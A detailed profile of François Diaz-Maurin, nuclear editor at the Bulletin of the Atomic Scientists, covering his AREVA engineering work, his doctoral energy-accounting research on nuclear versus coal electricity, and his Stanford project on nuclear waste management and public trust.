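# François Diaz-Maurin: from energy systems research to nuclear editor at the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists

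## His training, engineering work and posts

François Diaz-Maurin is a French-trained civil engineer and the editor for nuclear affairs at the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine and website about man-made threats to humanity. Before becoming a journalist, he worked in the nuclear industry for four years, earned a doctorate in Barcelona on the controversy over nuclear power, and held a research fellowship on nuclear waste that took him to Stanford University. He works from Barcelona.

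Most of the public information about this career probably comes from Diaz-Maurin himself. His staff page at the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *François Diaz-Maurin*, and his current Stanford page, CISAC's *François Diaz-Maurin*, share the same paragraphs almost word for word, so neither independently confirms the other. A few records come from other sources, mainly the European Union's files on his fellowship. There is no particular reason to doubt the profiles, but they have gaps that comparing them doesn't fill.

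### Reactors and the Hanford plant

Diaz-Maurin studied civil engineering at the University of Rennes 1, in western France, earning a bachelor's degree in 2004 and a master's in 2007, both with distinction. According to a short biography that accompanied his December 2017 talk at Stanford, CISAC's *A new perspective on nuclear waste management* (2017), he then worked on the design of nuclear energy technologies, in Paris in 2007 and 2008 and in Boston in 2009 and 2010. He was employed by AREVA Inc. North America and AREVA Federal Services, both part of the French nuclear group AREVA. Later profiles don't name the company but add that he worked on the safety design of new reactors and of a plant to treat nuclear weapons waste at Hanford, in Washington state.

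The public record does not show which reactors these were. AREVA's main new model at the time, the EPR, was a light-water reactor, the most common type of nuclear power reactor, which uses ordinary water as its coolant. The fuel needs cooling even after the reactor shuts down, because the radioactive atoms left by fission keep decaying and giving off heat. Much of safety design therefore aims to keep water reaching the fuel when a pump, a pipe or the power supply fails, and to keep radioactive material inside the building if the water doesn't get there. Fuel that has been through a reactor, called spent fuel, is highly radioactive, and Diaz-Maurin later researched what to do with it.

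The US government made plutonium for its nuclear weapons at Hanford during the Second World War and the Cold War. Plutonium forms in uranium fuel while a reactor runs. Workers dissolved the spent fuel and separated the plutonium chemically, a process called reprocessing, which left large amounts of radioactive liquid. High-level waste, the most radioactive nuclear waste, comes from this kind of reprocessing, though many countries also count spent fuel that they plan to discard. Hanford's reprocessing waste went into underground tanks. The Energy Department's Hanford Site office counts 56 million gallons (roughly 210 million liters) of radioactive and chemical waste in 177 tanks.

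The plant turns liquid radioactive waste, which can leak from old tanks, into solid glass for storage and disposal. This process is called vitrification. Operators mix the waste with glass-forming materials and heat it to 2,100 degrees Fahrenheit (about 1,150 Celsius) in two 300-ton melters. The glass then goes into stainless steel containers 4 feet wide and 7.5 feet tall, according to the Hanford Site's *Over 100,000 Gallons of Hanford Tank Waste Turned to Glass*. The waste stays just as radioactive, but the glass holds the radioactive atoms in a stable solid, which makes it much harder for water to carry them away.

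The plant was due to start in 2007, the year Diaz-Maurin finished his master's degree, but the American Nuclear Society's *Vit Plant delayed* reports that a court granted the project five delays. The plant produced its first glass from tank waste only in October 2025, some fifteen years after he left Boston, according to *The Hanford Site Begins Solidifying Tank Waste in Glass* (2025) by Bechtel, the plant's builder.

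Crews had treated about 50,000 gallons and filled 34 containers by February 2026, and the first containers were in a disposal cell by April, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Hanford places first vitrified waste containers in disposal cell* (2026). The total passed 100,000 gallons in May. In October it stood at 250,000, according to The Daily Chronicle's *1 year later, Eastern Washington state plant ramps up radioactive waste treatment* (2026). The work is speeding up, since the plant needed about seven months for the first 100,000 gallons and about five for the next 150,000, but the total is still less than half of one percent of what the tanks hold.

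So far the plant treats only the easier part of the waste, the less radioactive portion that the Energy Department calls low-activity waste. It makes up about 90 percent of Hanford's total, according to *Nuclear Waste Cleanup*, a report from the engineering magazine ENR. In July 2026 Bechtel was still enclosing the building for high-level waste and working to bring its design to 90 percent complete. A consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces, requires treatment of high-level waste to begin by 2033.

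There is also a dispute over whether the low-activity waste should be put in glass at all. The American Nuclear Society article on the delays argues that the chemistry of this waste is much better suited to grouting, which means mixing it into a cement-like solid, and that everybody else handles such waste this way. The Energy Department has since moved partway toward grouting. In August 2026, it invited public comment on permit changes for a "glass plus grout" strategy, as announced in the Hanford Site's *Event Calendar* (2026).

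Diaz-Maurin presumably worked on the plant from Boston, since AREVA Federal Services handled the group's American government business, but the public record does not show which part of the design he worked on or what became of it. Across his two engineering jobs, he worked on proposed reactors and on the cleanup of material that the weapons program had produced decades earlier.

### Barcelona and Stanford

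After Boston he left industry for the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona. An undated profile at ELEEP, a network of young energy and environment specialists, describes him as a doctoral candidate in the university's Integrated Assessment research group. He worked there with Mario Giampietro on a method for comparing nuclear power with other energy sources. He received his doctorate in 2013, summa cum laude and with the university's "Extraordinary Ph.D." award. He stayed on as a postdoctoral researcher and still held that post in 2015. His own profiles don't cover the years between the doctorate and Stanford.

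Diaz-Maurin's profiles call him a founding member of Emerging Leaders in Environmental and Energy Policy (ELEEP), a network that the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, set up in 2011 with the Ecologic Institute in Berlin. The Ecologic Institute credits one of its own executives and Atlantic Council colleagues with founding ELEEP, so "founding member" probably means that he belonged to the first group of members. The network grew to about 100 American and European members, who debated online and met on study tours. His member profile dates from his doctoral years, so he must have joined by 2013.

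According to the profiles, he has also advised members of the European Parliament on nuclear questions. The profiles give no names or dates, and the public record does not show what the advice was about.

In 2017 he went to Stanford on two overlapping awards. A MacArthur Foundation award made him a visiting scholar in nuclear security at the university's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) from 2017 to 2019. A Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowship, a European Union grant for researchers who move between countries, ran from 2017 to 2020.

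CORDIS, the EU's database of the research it funds, lists his European grant as a Global Fellowship, which pays for a period outside Europe and then a return. The coordinator was Amphos 21, a consulting firm in Barcelona, and CISAC was the partner. In the project, ENTRUST, he looked for ways to manage nuclear waste that the public could trust. According to a separate CORDIS report on the results, he trained for it at Stanford by sitting in on classes, reading the scientific literature, going to workshops and interviewing experts on the technical and social sides of the subject. His profiles list the subjects of this training as nuclear materials, nuclear security and the geochemistry of radionuclides (how radioactive atoms behave in rock and water). None of these is a standard part of a civil engineer's education. For the European half of the project, he applied his methods to the waste programs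 of France, Belgium and Switzerland.

Those three programs all plan to bury waste in clay. A geological repository is a deep underground site built to isolate nuclear waste for many thousands of years. Most specialists think spent fuel and high-level waste should go in one, including the kind of glass Hanford is supposed to make. Repositories have proved very hard to build. When the fellowship ended, none in the world was taking commercial spent fuel or highly radioactive waste, according to CORDIS's *A fresh perspective on nuclear waste management*. Hanford has not yet made any high-level glass, and when it does, the glass will first go into interim storage.

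CISAC, which hosted him, is a research center in Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies. It brings scientists and engineers together with political scientists to work on international security, and nuclear weapons and nuclear materials are among its oldest subjects. Visiting scholars and postdoctoral fellows come for a year or two. Civilian nuclear waste is relevant to the center's work because some of the same materials matter for both electricity and weapons. During Diaz-Maurin's stay, CISAC was running an initiative called "Reset of U.S. Nuclear Waste Management Policy", to which his project contributed. He still has a profile page there.

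### The Bulletin

The fellowship ended in 2020, and the earliest dated evidence of him on the Bulletin's staff is from June 2022. The public record does not show what he did in between. In an interview for the CORDIS article after the project ended, he said he planned to keep working with waste organizations and laboratories in Europe and the United States, and that he wanted to use his methods to help communities facing decisions about nuclear waste. He did not mention plans to go into journalism.

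The Bulletin published Diaz-Maurin's *Small modular reactors get a reality check about their waste* on 17 June 2022 and identified him in it as associate editor, though he may well have started earlier. In it, he interviewed Lindsay Krall, who had also been a MacArthur fellow at CISAC, about the waste that small reactors would produce, so his journalism was still close to his research at that point.

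He later became editor, probably after February 2023. Stanford FSI's older profile, *François Diaz-Maurin*, still lists him as associate editor, and its newest article is from that month. The current CISAC profile lists him as editor and includes an article from March 2026. Nobody seems to have announced the change, and institutions are often slow to update such pages, so the evidence doesn't narrow the date much further. The public record also doesn't show why he left industry for research, or research for journalism.

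Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and University of Chicago scientists who had worked on the first atomic bombs founded the Bulletin, the organization he joined, in 1945. It is an independent nonprofit that publishes a free website and a magazine every two months for the general public, policymakers and scientists. It covers nuclear risk, climate change and disruptive technologies such as biotechnology and artificial intelligence. The founders were worried about the bomb, but the first editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, was already writing about a Pandora's box of technology, according to an interview with Salon (2026).

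Most people know the Bulletin for the Doomsday Clock, which it created in 1947 to express the danger of a man-made global catastrophe as minutes or seconds to midnight. The Bulletin's Science and Security Board sets the Clock every year after consulting a Board of Sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates. On 27 January 2026, the board set it at 85 seconds, four seconds closer than the year before and the closest ever. The Bulletin's *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) gives the board's reasons, including a renewed arms race among the major powers, the coming expiry of New START, the last major treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, and the spread of AI through the armed forces of the United States, Russia and China. The board sets the Clock by expert judgment rather than a formula. Diaz-Maurin works on the publishing side, and the setting is the board's decision.

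In that job, he has moved beyond the subject of nuclear waste. The March 2026 article on his Stanford page is about Iran's highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains less than 1 percent U-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction, and light-water reactors usually run on fuel with 3 to 5 percent. Uranium counts as highly enriched at 20 percent or more. Weapons designers generally want about 90 percent, but most of the enrichment work needed to get there is done by the time uranium reaches 20 percent.

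## His doctoral research: comparing nuclear and fossil electricity

Diaz-Maurin finished his thesis, *The Viability and Desirability of Alternative Energy Sources: Exploring the Controversy over Nuclear Power*, in October 2013. In this kind of research, an energy source is viable if a society has the workers, machines and fuel to keep it running, and desirable if people want what it brings. He studied viability mostly with numbers and the controversy mostly through history, in papers and reports published between 2011 and 2015.

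He did this work in Giampietro's research group. Its members study a society somewhat as a biologist studies an organism, which takes in energy and uses part of it to stay alive. For electricity, they study how much energy and working time the power supply uses and how much remains for everything else.

### The energy grammar

A joule of coal and a joule of electricity are equal only as heat, yet energy comparisons often convert everything into joules and add up the results. Coal can't run a computer until a power plant converts it into electricity, and the plant loses more than half of the energy.

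The analyst first has to separate primary energy sources, which are energy as found in nature, such as coal in the ground or uranium ore, from energy carriers, which are the forms people use, such as electricity, heat or fuel. In *Assessing the Viability of Power-Supply Systems* (2012), Diaz-Maurin calculated that France in 2009 used 3.55 joules of primary energy for each joule of electricity that reached users, 1.69 for each joule of fuel and 1.10 for each joule of heat. These ratios depend on a convention, because uranium isn't burned as fossil fuels are. The usual method, which he followed, counts a reactor's primary energy as roughly the fuel that an ordinary thermal plant would have needed to make the same electricity.

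Choices like this one affect the result, but readers rarely see them. In *A "Grammar" for assessing the performance of power-supply systems*, Diaz-Maurin and Giampietro (2013) proposed that analysts declare these choices before calculating anything. Their "grammar" is a set of explicit rules for what to count in a comparison and in which categories.

A reactor and a coal plant make heat in different ways, but the work around them is similar. In an earlier report, *Biophysical requirements of power-supply systems* (2012), Diaz-Maurin compared nuclear and fossil power by dividing both into the same four stages: mining, refining or enriching the fuel, generating heat and electricity, and handling the waste or pollution. For these stages he counted the electricity, fossil fuel, labor and materials each system needs. The later work also separates direct inputs, which keep the process running,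 from indirect ones, which go into building and maintaining the facilities.

The results are then checked against two kinds of limits. External limits come from nature and concern the amount of coal or uranium available and the waste and pollution that a system produces. Internal limits come from society and concern the people, equipment, electricity and fuel it can spare for making more electricity. For example, a country with plenty of coal may have too few miners.

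The grammar rules out calculations like the following one. A 1,300-megawatt light-water reactor that runs at 79 percent of capacity over the year has an average output of about 1,027 megawatts. Over 8,760 hours, it produces about 9,000 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity. Diaz-Maurin estimates that running the four stages takes 250 gigajoules (GJ) of fossil fuel per GWh, so this reactor depends on 2.25 million GJ of fossil fuel a year. One GWh is 3,600 GJ, so the reactor's output is 32.4 million GJ. Dividing the fuel by the output gives 6.9 percent.

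That percentage is not the share of its output that the reactor uses up, because the fuel is mostly oil for mines, factories and vehicles, and a reactor produces no oil. The percentage also depends on the accounting method. If both quantities are first converted into primary energy with the French ratios, it drops to 3.3 percent for the same reactor. The grammar therefore keeps fuel and electricity in separate columns.

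Diaz-Maurin didn't always keep to this. Later in the same report, when he tested nuclear power against the French economy, he added the reactor's 33 megawatt-hours of electricity (119 GJ) to its 250 GJ of fuel and used the total, 369 GJ.

### Nuclear and coal side by side

The fossil plant in the comparison is a coal plant of an advanced type that turns the coal into gas before burning it. Diaz-Maurin looked at it with and without carbon capture, and at the reactor with and without reprocessing of its spent fuel. These are his figures for each GWh of electricity, from *Assessing the Viability of Power-Supply Systems*:

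| Input per GWh | Coal | Coal with carbon capture | Reactor | Reactor with reprocessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, direct (MWh) | 3.2 | 120 ± 6 | 33 ± 0.4 | 34 ± 0.4 |
| Fossil fuel, direct (GJ) | 160 | 210 | 250 ± 130 | 480 ± 130 |
| Fossil fuel, indirect (GJ) | 2.3 | 4.0 | 110 ± 9 | 100 ± 9 |
| Labor, direct (hours) | 65 | 87 | 480 | 410 |
| Labor, indirect (hours) | 15 | 28 | 160 | 160 |
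| Power capacity, direct (kW) | 2.6 | 2.8 | 4.1 ± 2.1 | 7.9 ± 2.1 |
| Power capacity, indirect (kW) | 0.04 | 0.05 | 1.8 ± 0.1 | 1.6 ± 0.1 |

The fuel rows can't include the coal that the plant burns to make electricity, because that coal would come to thousands of gigajoules per GWh. It is the plant's primary energy source, as uranium is the reactor's.

Diaz-Maurin and Giampietro drew their main results from the same figures. Nuclear power needs 570 to 640 hours of labor per GWh, five to eight times the 80 to 115 hours for coal. It also needs "about twice" the power capacity, though a like-for-like comparison of the figures gives 2.2 to 3.3 times. They suggested that this might explain why investors hesitate. They added that nuclear power does no better on external limits, citing the relative scarcity of its primary energy source as one example. But coal does far worse on carbon dioxide,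 which is also an external limit.

Power capacity, the least familiar of these measures, refers to the machines that convert energy and how fast they can do it. In a later working paper, *Power capacity* (2015), Diaz-Maurin compared it to the bucket a family uses to draw water from a well. If the bucket has a big enough hole, the family goes thirsty however much water the well holds. Most energy statistics record the yearly flow of energy, which corresponds to the water, and leave out power capacity.

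The capacity figures in the table add very little evidence of their own. For both reactors and for the coal plant without carbon capture, they are the fuel figures divided by about 61. So the finding that nuclear power needs more power capacity mostly repeats the finding that it needs more fuel, and the reactor's direct fuel figure has an error margin of about half its value.

The labor figure is probably no more reliable, although it appears to be. Its inputs are in the data annex to *The Problem of the Competitiveness of Nuclear Energy* (2011), an earlier working paper by Diaz-Maurin. Running the reactor takes 400 person-years of work each year. At 1,800 hours per person and 9,000 GWh per year, that is 80 hours per GWh. Enriching the uranium and making the fuel add about 24. This leaves more than 370 of the 480 direct hours per GWh, nearly all of which must come from mining.

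The annex's own mining data give a much smaller number. In the six countries it covers, about 9,500 workers produced about 23,000 tonnes of uranium a year, or 2.41 tonnes each. The reactor needs 150 to 180 tonnes a year, which would take 60 to 75 miners and add about 15 hours per GWh.

The likely cause is a conversion from uranium to ore. Diaz-Maurin assumed that each miner digs 80 tonnes of ore a year, which follows from 2.41 tonnes of uranium if the ore contains 3.06 percent uranium oxide. But 3.06 percent is the simple average of six national grades, and Canada's 17.6 percent pulls it up. The other five lie between 0.03 and 0.41 percent. Applying 80 tonnes per miner to ordinary ore of around 0.15 percent increases the mining work more than twentyfold and brings the total very close to the published 480 hours.

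If that is what happened, direct labor should be about 120 hours and the total about 280. Nuclear power would then need roughly two and a half to three and a half times as much labor as coal, instead of five to eight times as much. EconPapers, an index of economics research, lists only ten citations of the 2013 article, so perhaps few people have had reason to check its figures.

### Is nuclear power viable in France?

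In *Assessing the Viability of Power-Supply Systems*, Diaz-Maurin drew on these figures to compare what each system needs with what the French power sector as a whole used per GWh in 2009. He concluded that nuclear energy was "not viable" in France in terms of labor and power capacity.

This is an odd conclusion about the country that relies most on nuclear power. He saw the difficulty and suggested that hydropower, which seems to need much less labor and capital, makes up for the reactors' high requirements.

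His numbers don't really support a conclusion that strong. The sector used 476 hours of direct labor per GWh, and the reactor needs about the same, 480, or 410 with reprocessing. The benchmark for direct power capacity is 7.9 kilowatts, and the reactor needs 4.1, or 7.9 with reprocessing. Among the labor and power capacity measures, nuclear power clearly exceeds the benchmark only in the labor for building and maintaining plants, at 160 hours against 90. The reactor also exceeds the benchmark of 235 GJ for direct energy use, needing 369 GJ, or 602 GJ with reprocessing. But the coal plant with carbon capture needs even more, 642 GJ, and he doesn't mention energy use in his conclusion.

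The benchmark also has two problems. Reactors supplied about three quarters of French electricity, so the sector average is largely their own average, and the reactor's figure can hardly be far from it. The French labor statistics also include no uranium mining, since France imports its uranium, while mining seems to make up most of the reactor's 480 hours. The near-tie therefore comes from comparing two different things, which the grammar was supposed to prevent. He did call the method "a tentative protocol".

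### Five reasons for weak competitiveness

Diaz-Maurin first tried to explain, using physical quantities, why nuclear electricity struggles to compete on price. He gave five reasons in *The problem of the competitiveness of nuclear energy* (2011).

The first reason is that nuclear power depends on oil, which in his view limits its role as a carbon-free alternative. The second is the choices a country makes about its fuel cycle, above all whether to reprocess. In his later figures, reprocessing nearly doubles the direct fuel requirement but saves some labor, presumably because recycled material replaces some of the mined uranium. The third is uncertainty about the process itself, which is great enough that his annex entirely omits the labor for storing and disposing of high-level waste in the case without reprocessing.

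He also blamed inertia, because everything about nuclear power takes a long time and leaves operators little flexibility. The annex lists 18,700 person-years of labor to build the reactor and 8,400 to dismantle it. His last reason was a low "power level", meaning roughly that the system delivers energy slowly for the equipment and labor it requires.

The claim about oil is the easiest to test, because the annex contains the necessary data. Diaz-Maurin estimated that each GWh of nuclear electricity requires 7.8 tonnes of oil, or 13.4 with reprocessing, and assumed that each tonne releases 3.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide. That works out at about 27 grams per kilowatt-hour, or 46 with reprocessing. Coal plants usually emit between 800 and 1,000 grams. In his data, carbon capture cuts the coal plant's direct emissions from 2.7 to 0.3 million tonnes a year, but the plant would probably still emit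 more per kilowatt-hour than the reactor.

Others have put the figure for nuclear power both lower and higher. The British government's Climate Change Committee assumed six grams for the planned Hinkley Point C plant. Barnham, in *False solution*, an opinion piece for The Ecologist, argued that the true value was probably well above 50. Even at 50 grams, nuclear electricity would emit a small fraction of what coal does. Diaz-Maurin was right that it isn't carbon-free, but its dependence on oil doesn't limit its usefulness against climate change very much. That dependence could also shrink as mines and factories switch to electricity.

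The claim about cost has held up better. The Berlin-based study *Flexible nuclear power and fluctuating renewables* (2023) describes both construction costs and building times as escalating. Flamanville 3, a French reactor of AREVA's EPR type, first supplied the grid in December 2024, about twelve years late and at roughly four times its original budget. In 2023, the solar trade publication pv magazine reported that researchers from the European Environmental Bureau, the Stockholm School of Economics and the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research had found that renewables already beat nuclear power on both cost and speed. The European Environmental Bureau campaigns on environmental issues, so it isn't neutral, but the delays and overruns in Europe and the United States are beyond dispute.

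But high costs don't show that his explanation is correct. Mining, enrichment and fission work much the same way everywhere, so if physical requirements were the main cause, costs should be similar too. Yet South Korea and China have built light-water reactors for far less than France, Britain or the United States. Wages, interest rates, regulation and builders' experience must account for much of the difference. The recent studies also differ from his in that they mostly compare nuclear power with wind and solar, while he compared it with coal.

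### From numbers to narratives

By 2015, Diaz-Maurin had become more doubtful about what analysts can settle with numbers. In *Power capacity*, he wrote that it is "virtually impossible" to have one correct assessment of energy conversions. An engineer meeting the evening peak in demand looks at hours, a statistician at years, and a planner replacing power plants at decades. Each gets a different picture, and analysts have to take responsibility for the one they choose.

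He had been thinking along these lines since the Fukushima accident of March 2011. In *Els càlculs eren d'un accident nuclear cada 45 anys* (2011), an interview with the Catalan magazine El Temps that month, he said that engineers had calculated one nuclear accident every 45 years, but that there had been five in 40. The five presumably include three reactors at Fukushima that a single tsunami disabled, so the count depends on what one calls an accident. He also said, more generally, that designers try to anticipate what could happen and always miss something. In *Fukushima* (2011), an article on the accident from the same month, he wrote that no reactor design is free of risk.

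He developed this into a study of American nuclear history, *The unresolved controversy over nuclear power* (2015), with Zora Kovacic, a development economist in the same group. They examined the narratives that governments, industry and other groups had told about the technology. In this research, a narrative is a story about a technology's purpose and promise, and it determines what people measure. If the story is about a machine that makes electricity, people measure how well the machine works and may not measure what happens to its waste.

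Their main tool was the holon, a concept from complexity theory for something that is both a whole and a part of something larger. They used it to separate the meaning of nuclear power from its realization. The meaning is what people expect of it, as expressed in the narrative. The realization is what happens as companies build the plants and designs and regulations change. They identified the main actors and the dominant narrative of each period, then compared the meaning with the realization over time.

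They repeatedly found that experience with costs, accidents and waste did not match what government and industry had promised. They attributed this to different groups looking at different levels. Planners had mostly taken the engineer's view, which concentrates on the plant and leaves out its effects on the economy, the environment and society. Critics were often looking at those effects. Both sides could be right about what they saw and still disagree, and more data about the plant wouldn't have resolved the disagreement.

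This is a convincing account of why the argument never ends. Diaz-Maurin and Kovacic also wanted to know why countries kept deploying reactors despite bad experience. According to UABDivulga's *New Approach to the Analysis of the Unresolved Controversy over Nuclear Power* (2015), a summary from their university, they offered "one possible explanation", which was that the models and scientific information behind the decisions seem not to respond to accidents and systemic problems.

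The American case doesn't fit this argument well. Utilities in the United States canceled more than a hundred planned reactors, mostly in the 1970s and 1980s, as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected. The people paying for the plants did respond to experience, whatever the official story was. Narratives can show what supporters believed and which problems they were slow to notice. Showing that those beliefs got reactors built would require separating them from other causes, such as public money, the oil crises of the 1970s and the ownership of the utilities. France would be a useful comparison because its engineers started from an American reactor design and made similar promises for it, but its state-owned utility built dozens.

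## His Stanford research on nuclear waste and public trust

Diaz-Maurin and Kovacic had found that experience fell short of official promises on several subjects, including waste. Diaz-Maurin worked directly on waste at Stanford from 2017. Governments had paid for research on deep burial for decades, yet no country had a working repository for spent fuel from power plants. At the end of 2017, the United States alone kept about 82,500 metric tons of this fuel at 79 locations, according to *Integration of the Back-end of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (Diaz-Maurin and Ewing, 2020).

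Many experts blamed the public, and Dobson and O'Leary's *Nuclear challenges* calls public opinion the greatest barrier to a long-term solution. Diaz-Maurin partly agreed, but in his 2017 talk at CISAC he traced public concern to a lack of trust in the scientific basis for decisions about waste, especially the choice of a site. If he was right, publicizing a finished plan would not help much, and waste agencies would have to earn trust while developing it.

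### Repositories in late 2026

Finland is the closest to burying spent fuel. On 22 October 2026, its government licensed the waste company Posiva to operate Onkalo, a repository about 430 meters down in the bedrock of the southwest coast. It can take 6,500 tonnes of uranium in about 3,300 canisters, at up to 60 a year, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). Posiva still has to finish its tests and pass an inspection by the nuclear regulator, and has given no starting date. Posiva estimates that the fuel will take about 100,000 years to become no more radioactive than uranium ore, according to eNCA's *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026).

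Sweden broke ground on its own repository at Forsmark in January 2025. The United States now has about 95,000 metric tons of spent fuel and no permanent site for it, according to Joule Post's *Finland Licensed the World's First Deep Geological Repository in October 2026* (2026). Under its Cigéo project, France plans to bury its most dangerous waste 500 meters underground near the village of Bure. A public inquiry ended in a favorable opinion in September 2026. Boursorama's *Déchets nucléaires* (2026) describes this as an essential step, but the government has not yet authorized the repository.

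One deep repository, the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) in a New Mexico salt bed, has operated since 1999. It takes only transuranic waste from the American weapons program, meaning waste that contains plutonium or other elements heavier than uranium. The law bars it from taking spent fuel or high-level waste.

### The ENTRUST method

ENTRUST is short for "Building Trust in Nuclear Waste Management through Participatory Quantitative Story Telling". It dealt with strategies for the back end of the fuel cycle, which is everything that happens to fuel after it leaves the reactor: storage at the plant, possibly storage at a central site, transport and burial.

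The stories are narratives in the sense he used in his earlier work. In quantitative story telling, a method developed by Giampietro and his colleagues, analysts check several competing narratives against physical, economic and social limits. They can rule out a story that couldn't come true, but the checks can't show which of two workable stories is better, so people have to discuss what they want. "Participatory" means that the discussion includes the people who would live with the decision.

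In the 2020 overview, Diaz-Maurin and Ewing set out three steps. In an invented example, a utility wants to leave its spent fuel beside a closed reactor for sixty years, and the town next door wants it gone in ten. Analysts would first use the available data, such as cooling times, costs and transport routes, to build a scenario for each option. They would then show the scenarios to the utility, the town, the regulators and state and federal officials, who would compare them with their own view of the problem. The town might point out that nobody has calculated what happens if the fuel never leaves. The analysts would revise the scenarios, and the authorities would decide only once the participants had reached a consensus.

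Most of this stayed a proposal. According to CORDIS, the plan was to test the method in CISAC's Reset initiative and then develop a strategy for the EU. The results CORDIS later published describe three analytical tools. One surveys the scientific literature on nuclear waste since 1940, another compares methods for long-term storage of spent fuel, and the third compares disposal sites by their geology. The results mention no community sessions or finished EU strategy.

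The two comparison tools score each option on several criteria. Somebody still has to decide how much each criterion counts, and people with different narratives are likely to disagree about that. So he finished much of the quantitative part, but the part meant to build trust was still mostly a plan.

CORDIS also reports that he worked with European waste organizations and American national laboratories to bring his methods into their research programs. It does not name them, and there is no public evidence that any waste program has based a decision on ENTRUST. Diaz-Maurin and Ewing thought the full process was impossible under existing American institutions, because it would probably produce several small-scale strategies instead of one national policy. They called for a new organization devoted to waste, as Finland, Sweden, Switzerland and Canada have.

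### The trouble with large canisters

Rodney Ewing, a Stanford mineralogist, had chaired the federal board that reviews the Energy Department's waste program. He co-wrote four of the five publications listed in CORDIS's *Building trust in nuclear waste management through participatory quantitative story telling*. The fifth is a commentary on low-level radiation that Diaz-Maurin published in the Bulletin in 2018, before he worked there.

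In their 2020 overview, they mainly argue that the people in charge of each stage make choices that make sense for that stage but cause trouble at the next. Their best example is the storage canister.

After some years in a cooling pool, spent fuel goes into dry storage. American utilities like large canisters because using fewer of them means less handling, lower costs and less radiation for workers. But a large canister holds more heat. Some have to stay at the plant for several decades before their heat and radiation are low enough for transport. Others have no transport certificate.

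Burying the large canisters is harder still, because many repository designs surround the canister with clay, which loses some of its protective properties if it gets too hot. The design for Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the federal government planned to bury the country's spent fuel, leaves the tunnels open instead of filling them with clay. According to Diaz-Maurin and Ewing, the large canisters are compatible only with that disposal concept unless workers repackage the fuel.

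The Energy Department has designed a small standard canister for storage, transport and disposal. It holds four fuel assemblies (bundles of fuel rods) from a pressurized water reactor or nine from a boiling water reactor. The overview cites an estimate that repackaging could involve about 11,800 large canisters, holding 277,000 pressurized water reactor assemblies and 206,000 boiling water reactor assemblies. These would fill roughly 69,000 and 23,000 small canisters, respectively. Workers would therefore have to fill about 92,000 small canisters, nearly eight for each large one they opened, and they would lose the low radiation exposure that was a reason for choosing large canisters.

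Switching to small canisters earlier would avoid part of this. A 2016 estimate put the saving at 2 to 8 percent of the total cost of managing the fuel, and it shrinks with every year of delay. The utilities have no incentive to switch, since they would do the extra handling and someone else would benefit.

This is a strong argument for planning the stages together, but it has less to do with trust than Diaz-Maurin and Ewing suggest. A government could probably fix much of the canister problem without any public deliberation, by choosing a repository design and paying utilities to pack for it. Trust is more clearly at issue in the software for such planning. The Energy Department restricted access to most of its tools, so outsiders couldn't test alternatives of their own. Diaz-Maurin and Ewing wanted more people to be able to, partly because a strategy that only the current administration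 can analyze is likely to change with the next one.

### *Mission Impossible?*

In their earlier paper, *Mission Impossible?* (2018), Diaz-Maurin and Ewing argued that almost everybody underestimates how complicated disposal is. Experts overestimate how readily society will accept a sound technical plan, and policymakers tend to think the problem is simple.

Their remedy was a common description of disposal systems, with 71 attributes grouped under waste, repository and site. They tried it on the Energy Department's safety assessment for Yucca Mountain, which contained about 300 sub-models. They matched the assessment's 23 model sub-components to the attributes and traced which sub-components fed data into which others, from before the repository closed to about 100,000 years afterward.

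The connections were densest in roughly the first thousand years after closure, when heat from the waste affects the rock, water and chemistry together. The metal waste package was involved in three of the four periods the authors studied, which they think explains why its failure affected the results so much. The department's own analysis had already identified corrosion of the package as a main source of uncertainty, so the exercise helps explain a known result rather than adding a new one. The authors called their scheme conceptual and at an early stage.

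They then turned to cases where law and engineering conflict. A Nature editorial had suggested that some of Hanford's high-level waste was really transuranic waste and could go to WIPP if relabeled. Diaz-Maurin and Ewing replied that relabeling the waste would not change its effects on the repository. WIPP's rules allow an average of up to 300 watts of heat per drum, but large amounts of waste giving off 60 to 300 watts per canister could deform the salt in ways that are hard to predict, so waste could meet the rules and still affect the repository.

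They also found that WIPP had too little room. Its legal capacity is 176,000 cubic meters, and transuranic waste was expected to fill about 151,000. That would leave about 25,000 for the country's vitrified defense waste, which would need about 32,000. The comparison isn't quite fair to the editorial, which proposed moving only waste that meets the technical definition of transuranic. Washington state's health department thought that up to 20 of Hanford's 177 tanks might qualify. The heat objection is probably weaker for those tanks too, since the hottest waste would be the last to be reclassified. The legal objection is stronger, because Congress had explicitly banned high-level waste from WIPP.

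Their Yucca Mountain case concerns how many years a safety assessment must cover. The Environmental Protection Agency had set the period at 10,000 years. In 1995, a National Academy of Sciences committee found no scientific basis for that limit. Nevada sued, and in 2004 a federal appeals court sent the rule back to the agency, which then extended the period to a million years. Diaz-Maurin and Ewing argued that longer periods made the models more complex and shifted the main uncertainty from water flowing through the rock to the waste package.

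The assessments they compare don't fit the second part of this very well. The earliest covered 100,000 years, and its result depended mostly on water flow, while the license application's 10,000-year result depended mostly on the waste package. The package's design also changed between those assessments, which may be the simpler explanation. They are more convincing when they doubt that anyone can know the time of greatest risk in advance, because an earthquake or a volcanic eruption could change it.

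### Finland and West Cumbria

Involving the public early was not a new idea. The Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, has described a shift from "decide, announce and defend" to "engage, interact and co-operate". Lehtonen (2019), in *History Trust and Mistrust Lessons From Radioactive Waste Disposal Megaprojects*, dates the first such efforts to the early 1990s, after local opposition had stalled site investigations in many countries. An earlier EU project, InSOTEC, warned against leaving technical issues out of public discussion. ENTRUST shares that concern and starts from the premise that people should help shape the technical plan as well as accept or reject it.

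Finland's success supports only part of this. Finnish law gives the host municipality a veto, and Eurajoki, which already had nuclear reactors, accepted the repository in 2000. World Nuclear News reported that Posiva's chief executive named the stability of Finnish society as one prerequisite for the license. But residents had little part in designing the repository. The design, with copper canisters and clay in hard rock, came from Swedish engineers and was largely settled before Eurajoki voted. Finland also has one main kind of waste and one kind of rock, and Diaz-Maurin and Ewing say such countries have less need of their approach.

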